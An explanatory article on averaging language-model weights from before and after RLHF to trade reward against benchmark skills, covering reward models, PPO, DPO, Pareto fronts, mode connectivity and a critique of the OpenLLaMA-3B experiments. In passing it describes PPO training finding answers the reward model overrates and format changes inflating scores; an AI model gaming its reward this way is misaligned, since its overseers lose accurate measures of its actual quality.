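# Averaging language-model weights from before and after RLHF to trade alignment against capability

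## The alignment tax and the two checkpoints being averaged

A language model's output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training happens in rounds, and engineers save the weights at the end of a round as a checkpoint. One of the later rounds is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a similar method, which adjusts the weights using people's judgements of the model's answers. People tend to prefer the new model's answers, but this training can also make the model worse at things it could do before, such as translating French or answering questions about a passage. Researchers have tried many ways to keep the better answers without this loss. One of the simplest is to average each weight in the checkpoint from before this round with the same weight in the checkpoint from after it. Averaging requires no further training and produces a single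 model of the same size, and changing the proportions gives a series of models between the two.

### From raw text to preferences

Pretraining comes first and takes nearly all the computing power. The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. It picks up translation, arithmetic, facts and much else, but it does not learn to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, which would be a reasonable continuation of a web page.

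Supervised instruction tuning deals with this by showing the model examples. For the InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the supervised checkpoint, written θ0 (θ stands for the full list of weights).

Preference training then starts from θ0 and ends at the preference-tuned checkpoint, θ1. In this stage, people compare answers written by models instead of writing answers themselves. It takes much less computation than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, the supervised round took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the preference round took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

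### How comparisons change the weights

Most methods begin by fitting a reward model, a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of text. Labelers at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred response y_w and a less preferred one y_l. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

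where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores means a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human demonstrations averaged zero), and a score of 6 from one reward model means nothing next to a 6 from another. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed among themselves only about 73% of the time. The score is a noisy stand-in for what people want.

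Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a limit on how much any one update can gain by shifting those probabilities. Left to run freely, this finds answers that the reward model overrates. The usual brake is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward

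$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀ is the same probability under the supervised checkpoint. The further the model's output distribution drifts from θ0's, the more it loses. The coefficient β needs some care: at both 0 and 2 labelers rated the resulting models poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

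Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It rests on a bit of algebra. If a model maximizes reward minus the KL penalty exactly, then the reward of any answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the reward-model loss above, and the prompt term cancels, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

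$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO training looks like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampling. It produces no reward score, so plotting reward for a DPO model requires a separate reward model.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RSF) keeps the reward model but drops the reinforcement learning. The current model generates n responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. The model is then trained with supervised fine-tuning on only the top-scoring response to each prompt, and the process repeats with the updated model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) brought weight averaging to this problem in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They used RSF for their main experiments and checked the results on PPO and DPO. The averaging recipe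 is the same for all three methods, since each starts from θ0 and produces a θ1 of the same shape.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of benchmark performance that comes with alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if an aligned model is worse at tasks people care about, people have an incentive to use the unaligned one. Their own PPO models lost performance in this way. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension (DROP often requires counting or comparing figures in the passage), and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. BLEU measures a similar overlap for translations. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, which zero-shot prompts lack.

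| Benchmark | Format | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
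| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

These 2022 results are now mostly of historical interest, but the size of the drops explains why the term "alignment tax" caught on. The zero-shot translation score fell by more than a third between GPT-3 and the PPO model. But zero-shot accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 56.3% to 70.4%. The tax therefore varies by skill, and some skills improve.

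The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues measured regressions from GPT-3, the pretrained model, whereas Lin and colleagues measure from θ0, the model after instruction tuning. On zero-shot DROP, PPO scored 14.4 points below GPT-3, but the supervised model had already lost 11.7 of those points. On zero-shot translation, it had lost only 2 of about 15. These subtractions are rough because the supervised model in the table trained for 16 epochs on the demonstrations, while PPO started from a version that trained for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. When θ0 and θ1 are averaged, the supervised endpoint is θ0, which already includes any damage from instruction tuning.

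OpenAI's remedy was a form of experience replay, which means mixing earlier training data into preference training. With each PPO update, the team also computed a next-word-prediction update on pretraining text, multiplied it by 27.8, and added the two. The resulting models, called PPO-ptx, are in the last column of the table. They recover much of the lost performance. SQuADv2 returns to GPT-3's level in the few-shot format and HellaSwag ends up above it, but DROP and translation still lag. Labelers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones.

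The remedy had drawbacks, though. The team used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes, which doubled the training time. Anyone copying the method also needs the pretraining data, which developers of open models often do not publish. The mix also reversed some of PPO's gains. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the share of the 175-billion-parameter model's answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% with plain PPO to 68.9% with the mix. With a prompt that also told the model to admit uncertainty, the share fell from 58.8% to 31.5%.

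A stronger KL penalty, which would have been a simpler fix, did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, even when the team raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward also dropped sharply. Keeping the model's answers on customer prompts close to an earlier model's is apparently not enough to preserve its reading comprehension.

Lin and colleagues later saw the alignment tax grow during RLHF on OpenLLaMA-3B, a much smaller open model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense question answering scores improved at first, then fell too.

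### Pareto fronts

With reward rising and skill falling there is usually no single best model, and comparisons need a rule for two measures at once. Take four invented models:

```
benchmark score
60 |   A
55 |           B
50 |
45 |       C
40 |               D
   +---+---+---+---+---
       1   2   3   4    reward
```

Model C is a bad choice because B has both a higher reward (3 against 2) and a higher benchmark score (55 against 45), so B is said to dominate C. No model dominates A, B or D, because moving from one of these three to another gains on one measure and loses on the other. They form the Pareto front, which consists of the models for which no other model in the set is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The choice among them depends on the use, so someone who needs a translator may want A, and someone building a chat assistant may want D.

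*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows the true Pareto front for real applications, since better data or hyperparameters could always yield better models. Researchers can only draw the front of the models that have been trained. When they claim that one method has a better front than another, they mean that they varied each method's settings, plotted the resulting models, and found that one method's points lay above and to the right of the other's. A method tested with fewer or worse settings will look worse than it is.

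### The mixing weight, and where the idea came from

Averaging produces such a set of models from only two checkpoints. The formula is

$$\theta(w) = (1 - w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1,$$

where the mixing weight w is the share of the preference-tuned checkpoint. At w = 0 the result is the supervised checkpoint, at w = 1 it is the preference-tuned one, and at w = 0.3 every weight in the model is 70% its old value and 30% its new one.

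The idea came from computer vision. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) studied image classifiers such as CLIP, which became more accurate on ordinary photographs after fine-tuning but less reliable on sketches, sculptures and odd camera angles. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning kept the accuracy on ordinary photographs and improved on earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on the unusual images. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) then averaged many fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and its name is now used for the whole family of methods. Lin and colleagues applied the two-checkpoint version to RLHF in a paper first posted in September 2023 and published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. They reported a better trade-off between alignment and capability than nearly all the alternatives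 they tried.

Rewarded soups use the same arithmetic, but every model being averaged has been through reinforcement learning. Rame and colleagues start from one supervised model and train several copies of it, each on its own reward. In one of their summarization experiments, one copy was trained on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy. Averaging the copies gives models that balance the two rewards, and the user can choose the balance afterwards without new training. The aim is to serve people who want different things from a model. Averaging θ0 and θ1 instead combines a model that has had no preference training with one that has, and it trades reward against a skill that preference training was not meant to improve.

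## How averaging produces a trade-off curve, and why the curve can bend outward

### From two checkpoints to a curve

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take the supervised checkpoint θ0 and the preference-tuned checkpoint θ1. They need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and they should share a training history.
2. Choose a mixing weight w between 0 and 1.
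3. Average each weight in θ0 with its counterpart in θ1, giving θ1 the share w. At w = 0.2, a weight of 0.50 in θ0 and 0.60 in θ1 becomes 0.52.
4. Evaluate the new model. Have it answer a set of prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and run the benchmarks.
5. Repeat with other values of w, and plot reward against benchmark score.

None of this involves further training, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) note in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that the merging doesn't need GPUs. The work is in step 4, because a sweep in increments of 0.1 produces nine new models, and each has to be run on every test. A sweep over KL penalties needs the same tests plus a training run for every point.

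Lin and colleagues averaged only the linear layers, the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks. These hold most of a transformer's weights, so the formula with a single w still describes their models fairly well. Hu and colleagues mostly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and used plain averaging as a check. They also used a different starting point, merging the pretrained model with the finished one, so their path covers instruction tuning as well as preference training.

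Software can average any two checkpoints whose weight arrays match, but the resulting model isn't guaranteed to work. For example, the code for *AlphaWiSE* (2026), a method for averaging versions of a multimodal model, checks only that both files list the same weight arrays in the same order and with the same shapes.

### The chord

On a plot of reward against benchmark score, the two checkpoints are two points, and the chord is the straight line between them. Anyone with both checkpoints can reach every point on the chord without averaging weights, by choosing one of the checkpoints at random for each prompt. Suppose θ0 has a mean reward of 1 and a benchmark score of 60, while θ1 has 3 and 50. If each prompt goes to θ0 or θ1 with equal probability, the expected reward is 2 and the expected benchmark score is 55, which is halfway along the chord. Changing the probability gives the other points.

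So averaging improves the trade-off only where its curve lies above the chord. Below the chord, an averaged model does worse than random routing between the two models. On the chord, it matches random routing but keeps only one model in memory instead of two.

A Pareto front may not show that the trade-off curve sags below the chord. If reward rises and the benchmark score falls all the way from θ0 to θ1, no averaged model dominates another, so all of them are on the front of that set even if the whole curve lies below the chord.

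(The coin-flipping arithmetic is exact for measures that are means over prompts, such as accuracy or mean reward. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so for translation the chord is only approximately what routing would achieve.)

### Three shapes

Here is an invented example in which both measures run from 0 to 1:

$$R(w) = 1 - (1-w)^2, \qquad B(w) = 1 - w^2.$$

R is the reward and B is the benchmark score. At w = 0.5 both equal 0.75, whereas both equal 0.5 at the midpoint of the chord. The sum R + B is 1 everywhere on the chord, but on this curve it is 1 + 2w(1 − w), which is greater than 1 for every w strictly between 0 and 1.

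In the straight case, R = w and B = 1 − w. In the inward case, R = w² and B = (1 − w)². Each cell below lists the reward R, then the benchmark score B.

| w | Outward | Straight | Inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.44, 0.94 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.94, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.06 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

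In the outward case, moving a quarter of the way to θ1 brings 44% of the reward gain and only 6% of the benchmark loss. The curve bends outward because the reward gain comes earlier than the benchmark loss. If R = w² and B = 1 − w², both measures change unevenly with w, but they change at the same rate, so the curve is exactly the chord.

The outward formulas have some basis, because near a smooth peak a score falls with the square of the distance from that peak. If θ0 were at the peak for the benchmark and θ1 at the peak for reward, averaging them would produce something like these curves, at least over short distances. Real checkpoints aren't guaranteed to be at these peaks, since nobody trained θ0 to maximize translation scores. If the benchmark score already slopes downward at θ0 in the direction of θ1, the losses start at once and the curve bends less.

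A real curve can also cross its chord. Hu and colleagues published scores for merges of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and the table below compares two of their measures. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. Calibration error, measured here on a set of exam questions, is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. The last column shows the chord's calibration error at the same IFEval score, calculated from the endpoints.

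| w | IFEval (%) | Calibration error | Error on the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 26.6 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 0.265 | 0.272 |
| 0.6 | 48.2 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 0.395 | 0.445 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 0.430 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

With spherical merges, where w = 0 is the pretrained model, the merged model is worse than the chord at w = 0.2 and clearly better at w = 0.9. Hu and colleagues claim a curve wholly above the chord for a different pair of measures, accuracy and calibration error on the same exam questions. Whether averaging beats the chord therefore depends on which two measures are compared and on the value of w.

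### Why the models in between work at all

A deep network multiplies weights from one layer by weights from the next, so the average of two good networks can be a bad one. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. It computes 3x both when a = 1 and b = 3 and when a = 3 and b = 1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives a = 2 and b = 2, so the averaged network computes 4x.

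The difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs shrinks quickly as the networks' weights get closer. If one network has a = 2.0 and b = 3.0 and the other has a = 2.1 and b = 2.9, their outputs are 6.00x and 6.09x, with a mean of 6.045x. Averaging their weights gives 6.0475x, which is almost the same. Halving the distance between the weights cuts this error to a quarter. For close checkpoints, averaging the weights is therefore much like averaging the outputs.

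Networks trained from different random starting points are far apart, and their neurons also don't line up. One network's third neuron might respond to dates while the other's third neuron responds to French and its date neuron is somewhere else. Averaging position by position blurs them together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes methods that first rearrange one network to match the other. *AlphaWiSE* explains that two checkpoints with a common ancestor don't need this because their neurons already correspond.

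Researchers call the property that averaging relies on linear mode connectivity. Early work had found that separately trained networks usually have a path of low loss between them, but the path may curve. Linear mode connectivity is the stronger condition that the straight line has low loss, and averaging only ever visits points on the straight line. *AlphaWiSE* measures departures from it with a barrier,

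$$\max_{w}\Big[L(\theta(w)) - \big((1-w)\,L(\theta_0) + w\,L(\theta_1)\big)\Big],$$

where L is the loss. The second part is the chord for that loss, so a barrier of zero means that no averaged model has a higher loss than the chord.

The barrier between θ0 and θ1 is likely to be small, because training for θ1 started at θ0 and preference training usually takes small steps. Lin and colleagues, for example, used learning rates of 10⁻⁵ for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 10⁻⁶ for PPO and DPO. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two more reasons. First, Frankle and colleagues (2020) linked linear connectivity to training stability, meaning roughly that once a network has settled down, copies trained onward from it with different random choices end up in the same low-loss region. Second, the large number of weights in a modern language model may make low-loss regions wider.

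Direct tests mostly support this. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares models tuned with two quite different methods, evolution strategies and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. When their weights were mixed in three different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above the straight line between the two original models' accuracies.

But sharing a base model does not guarantee that two models can be averaged well. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) tests averages of several fine-tuned versions of one base model by measuring the loss on correct answers to grade-school math problems. Between a supervised version and one tuned with an offline form of GRPO, the loss changed steadily in one direction. Between a version tuned with RIFT, whose own loss was 2.25, and a DPO version, it climbed steeply in the second half of the path, from 3.82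 to 7.06 and then 8.64. Part of that rise is an artifact, because the test scores the bare answer right after the prompt, while the DPO model writes long solutions first. The paper still concludes that averaging ruins this pair, even after allowing for length. However, these two versions were each tuned from a shared base, whereas θ1 was tuned directly from θ0.

### Connectivity does not put the curve above the chord

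Some definitions of linear mode connectivity allow an inward curve. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), a barrier exists only if some averaged model is noticeably worse than the worse endpoint. The inward example in the table of shapes passes this test on both measures, because neither measure drops below 0, its value at the worse endpoint. A stricter definition measures the barrier from the chord, and a curve that lies exactly on the chord passes with a barrier of zero.

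Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. They took connectivity as implying only interpolated performance, so a single averaged model that beats both endpoints at once should be hard to find. When they merged a supervised checkpoint with its preference-tuned successor, benchmark scores recovered but preference scores fell, and they then turned to merging at every step of training. However, beating both endpoints is a stricter test than lying above the chord. In the outward example, no averaged model beats θ0 on the benchmark or θ1 on reward, but the trade-off is still much better than flipping a coin between the two models.

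Averaging can also be useful when it only matches the trade-offs that more training would reach. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers code-writing models trained with graders of varying strictness. Averaging the two extreme models reproduced the frontier that had otherwise taken a family of reinforcement-learning runs. Rame and colleagues made a similar comparison to support their hypothesis that averaged weights are Pareto optimal, checking averages of their reward-specific models against models trained directly on mixtures of the rewards.

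The clearest evidence that the bend varies comes from Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*. They took OLMo 2 language models, trained copies of each further on a single kind of material (mathematics, for instance, or instructions), and averaged pairs of copies. Every pair had a common ancestor. For a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the averages involving the math copy fell below the chord. With 400 billion tokens of pretraining they lay about on it, and with 4 trillion mildly above. Averages of a 7-billion-parameter model with 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model with 5 trillion were clearly above. (Borodin and colleagues call the curves below the chord "concave" and those above it "convex", the reverse of how a calculus textbook would describe the outward R and B.)

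So the same procedure gives all three shapes, depending on how much pretraining came first and perhaps on the size of the model. These were pairs of specialists, so the results don't show where a particular RLHF pair will fall. Landing above the chord is also a modest achievement, because at every size and pretraining budget, training one model on a mixture of the two kinds of material worked better than averaging two specialists.

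### The feature-diversity argument

If connectivity doesn't explain an outward bend, some difference between the two models must. Averaging the weights of two linear classifiers is the same as averaging their outputs. In this simple case, Wortsman and colleagues found signs that the gain came from the two models making complementary predictions. Suppose two models classify a picture of a cat. The first gives cat 4 points, dog 5 and fox 1, so it answers "dog". The second gives cat 4, dog 1 and fox 5, so it answers "fox". The averaged scores are cat 4, dog 3 and fox 3, which gives the correct answer because the two models made different mistakes.

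*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023), an earlier paper with the same first author as the RLHF study, reports many such cases on unusual images when an image classifier was averaged with its fine-tuned version. The paper explains that the two models rely on different clues, or features, and that a varied set of weak clues is less likely to fail all at once. Lin and colleagues extended this argument from one task to two so that it would apply to the alignment tax.

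Their setting is a simplified classifier. One model is trained for task a and another for task b, with K classes in each task. Each model uses n features, and n_o of these are common to both. A feature normally points to the right class, but with probability p it fails and points to a class drawn at random. The averaged model uses equal shares, so w is always 0.5. Let ξ be its gain in accuracy over the task-a model on task a and over the task-b model on task b, averaged over the two. Proposition 5.1 compares ξ⁽¹⁾, the gain when the tasks have the same classes, with ξ⁽²⁾, the gain when they have no class in common. Write s = (1 − p)√n for the strength of a single model's evidence. The difference between the two gains is then

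$$\xi^{(1)} - \xi^{(2)} = F_p\!\left(s\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right) - F_p(s),$$

which is never negative, because n_o is at most n.

F_p converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. F_p(x) is the probability that K − 1 correlated normal variables, each with mean x, are all positive. Each variable represents the right class's lead over one of the wrong classes. F_p increases with x, so a larger x means a more accurate model.

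Take p = 0.5 and n = 16. A single model's argument is 0.5 × √16 = 2.00, and the averaged model's depends on the overlap:

| Shared features n_o | Averaged model | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The averaged model uses 32 features if the two models share none, which gives 0.5 × √32 = 2.83. The advantage disappears if they share all their features, because the averaged model then has only the original 16.

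The middle row seems to overstate the benefit of averaging. The proposition's formula is for averaging two models' outputs, where a shared feature counts double. Lin and colleagues instead average both the part that selects features and the part that weighs them, so a shared feature counts double in each part and four times in their product. With 8 shared features, the 16 unshared ones contribute 16 units of evidence and the shared ones 32, and half of the total is 24. The noise is √(16 + 8 × 16) = 12, and 24/12 is 2.00, no better than a single model. By this calculation, averaging helps only when the models share fewer than half their features, and it does slightly worse than a single model when they share more than half but not all.

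There is a more basic difficulty with using the proposition to explain a trade-off curve. When the two tasks have the same classes, either model does either task equally well, so there is no trade-off to improve. When the tasks have no class in common, the proof gives ξ⁽²⁾ = 0, because the averaged model exactly matches each specialist on its own task. Lin and colleagues read this as no improvement. But a model that does both jobs as well as the two specialists is far above the chord, since each specialist has learned nothing about the other's classes. The gain in the proposition is a gain over both parents, and it says little about the chord. (The perfect match is also a product of the toy setting, where a model has zero weights for classes it never saw and so can't interfere with the other.)

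The proposition fixes w at one half, so it can't describe the shape of a whole curve either. It compares similar tasks with dissimilar ones but doesn't compare averaging with other remedies, such as replay or a KL penalty.

Lin and colleagues extend the argument from the classifier to a transformer. Early layers handle basic matters such as the representation of words, which both chat and translation need. The two tasks are therefore similar at those layers, so averaging should help most there. This is plausible, but it is in some tension with the gain's other requirement, that the two models use different features. θ1 began as a copy of θ0, and the closeness that makes averaging work at all suggests a high n_o, at which the predicted gain disappears.

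### Averaging a third of the layers at a time

Lin and colleagues tested the prediction about early layers on OpenLLaMA-3B. They divided the model's 26 layers into an input part (1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26). Starting from θ1, they averaged one part with the same part of θ0, left the other two unchanged, and repeated this over a range of mixing weights.

Averaging each of the three parts of the model gave a different trade-off. Averaging only layers 1–8 raised both the reward and the task scores, which Lin and colleagues call "magical". Models trained with PPO and DPO showed the same pattern. This pattern led Lin and colleagues to develop Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which gives each part its own mixing weight.

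The result fits the feature-diversity argument and gives it some support, because it is surprising. θ1 was trained for reward, yet putting back some of the old weights in its early layers raised the reward further. But the experiment didn't measure which features the two checkpoints use or how many they share. If preference training had changed the early layers in ways that helped neither score, partly undoing those changes would also raise both scores, even without diverse features.

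Hu and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. They suggest that post-training pushes a model into a narrow minimum of the loss where it is overconfident, and that averaging moves it back toward the broader region around the pretrained weights, where it is better calibrated. They present this as an interpretation and acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why some merged models are more accurate than both parents.

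## How the OpenLLaMA-3B curves were measured

Most of the evidence that averaging beats other remedies for the alignment tax comes from one small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Lin and colleagues chose it because it needs less computing power than a 7-billion-parameter model and because its pretraining data is public, which they needed to test experience replay.

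### Making the two checkpoints

They produced θ0 by instruction-tuning OpenLLaMA-3B for one epoch on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. For preference training, they used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. They also trained their own reward model, with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and then one epoch on comparisons, but they don't name the model they started from.

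In the main experiment, θ1 comes from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Each round sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts at a temperature of 1, which means the model drew each word according to its own probabilities. The model was then trained on the best response to each prompt for two epochs, in batches of 32.

Over ten rounds, the model wrote about 655,000 responses and trained on about 20,000 of them, in 1,280 weight updates. Lin and colleagues also saved the models from rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 as intermediate stages of training between θ0 and θ1, and used them as the early-stopping comparison. To test most of the other remedies, they fine-tuned θ0 on the winning responses collected during the run, with the remedy added, instead of repeating the loop.

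For DPO, they used β = 0.1 in most runs and picked the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. They trained for up to three epochs and kept the model from the end of the first, again because of its loss. The model from halfway through that epoch had a slightly higher reward, so the right-hand end of the DPO curve isn't the highest-reward model they found.

They had much more trouble with PPO. The model would suddenly start refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences, and the reward would collapse. When the KL coefficient was below 0.05, this happened before the reward had peaked, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. To work around this, they went back to the model from three rounds before the collapse, reset the critic (a network that predicts how much reward is still to come), trained it alone for one round, and then continued. Training still tended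 to collapse after another 10 to 20 rounds, but it reached a much higher reward first. They ran PPO on the final settings with three random seeds and kept the best model.

### What the reward axis measures

The horizontal axis of the plots is labeled "HH RLHF Reward", where HH stands for helpful and harmless. Lin and colleagues call the scorer their own reward model. Several details suggest that it is the one they used in training, though they don't say so outright.

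They call the comparison between RSF and DPO unfair because DPO does not directly optimize the reward. That objection makes sense only if RSF did optimize the plotted reward. The PPO settings also include a "reward baseline" of 5.5625, a constant that PPO software typically subtracts from each score. This baseline falls within the range of the plotted rewards, about 5 to 7. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a different reward model would be unlikely to produce scores in the same narrow range.

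The axis is therefore almost certainly the proxy reward. RSF and PPO both optimized this reward during training, so a high score shows that the training worked as intended, but not whether people would also prefer the answers.

The scale itself is easier to read. The RSF curve covers a little less than 2 points, and a gap of 2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%, so the reward model predicts a strong preference for θ1 over θ0. (This is rough, because a gap between two averages does not convert exactly into an average probability.)

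In testing, each model generated at most 196 new tokens per response, perhaps 150 words, again by random sampling. The dataset and the label suggest that the prompts were helpful-and-harmless ones, but Lin and colleagues don't state how many they used or whether any had been used in training. Using few prompts would make the average reward noisy, and using training prompts would give θ1 an advantage it wouldn't have on new ones.

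### What the benchmark axes measure

The vertical axes group seven tests into three skills. The ranges below are approximate limits of the plots for the RSF experiment.

| Skill | Tests | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE, PIQA | accuracy | 53.8–55.2% |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | F1 | 11–18 |
| Translation | WMT 2014, French to English | BLEU | 5–30 |

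ARC consists of school science questions, and PIQA consists of questions about how to do everyday physical tasks. RACE comes from English reading exams, so it would fit equally well under reading comprehension. Each skill gets a single score, presumably the plain average of its tests, so a rise on one test can hide a fall on another.

Each of the three plots is scaled to fill its frame, so the ranges look equally large. But translation scores range over 25 BLEU points, enough to separate a usable translator from a broken one, while common-sense accuracy ranges over 1.4 percentage points. Even with 10,000 questions, an accuracy of 54% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that noise, because the mix of hard and easy questions is the same for every model. I would still be wary of ranking methods by the common-sense plot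 alone.

The low reading scores may reflect long answers as much as wrong ones, because F1 penalizes words beyond the reference answer. If the reference has two words and the model's ten-word answer contains both, the answer is correct but scores 33, while the two words alone would score 100. Preference training could therefore lower a model's F1 by making it wordier, even if its reading comprehension is unchanged. Lin and colleagues don't separate the two effects or state whether the prompts included worked examples, which would show the model how short an answer should be.

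A later experiment shows how much answer format can affect a score. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual model with reinforcement learning, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 35 points. The scoring looks for a final answer inside a box. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. By their calculation, the increase in boxed answers accounts for 95% of the gain. They haven't regraded the unboxed answers, so some of the gain may still reflect better mathematical skill.

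### Seeds and error bars

Lin and colleagues mention no error bars and describe no repeated training runs for RSF or DPO. They trained PPO with three seeds but used only the best one in the results, so the results don't show how much runs vary. Choosing the best of three also biases the results upward. If the reward is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of three will on average be 0.085 above the mean.

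Testing the same models on more prompts would reduce only part of the uncertainty. Every averaged model on a curve contains the same θ1, which comes from a single training run, so an unusually good or bad run shifts the whole curve. The points on a curve are therefore not independent results, even when there are many of them and the curve is smooth.

### What α = 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend a mixing weight of α = 0.2, which they claim reduces the alignment tax "without hurting alignment performance". Their formula is (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1, so α should be the same as w. They repeat this form when they average parts of the model, and they describe the averaging as going from the instruction-tuned model to the one after RLHF. Taken literally, the advice is to use a model that is 80% supervised checkpoint, and the claim is that it loses none of the reward.

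That would require a very unusual curve. In the hypothetical outward-bending example, where reward rises quickly at first, w = 0.2 gives only 36% of the reward gain. Alternatively, α in the experiments may have been the share of θ0, which would make the recommendation w = 0.8.

| α as printed | w if the formula is right | w if α is the share of θ0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
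| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The plotted ranges fit w = 0.8 better. One set of plots covers models with α between 0.2 and 0.4, some of which have slightly lower values in part of the network. Their rewards lie between about 6.6 and 7.0, at the top of the full range of 5 to 7, and their translation scores go down to about 10 BLEU. If the formula is right, these models are mostly the supervised checkpoint, yet they have at least 80% of the reward gain and some have lost most of their translation skill. Both results would be unsurprising if the models were mostly θ1.

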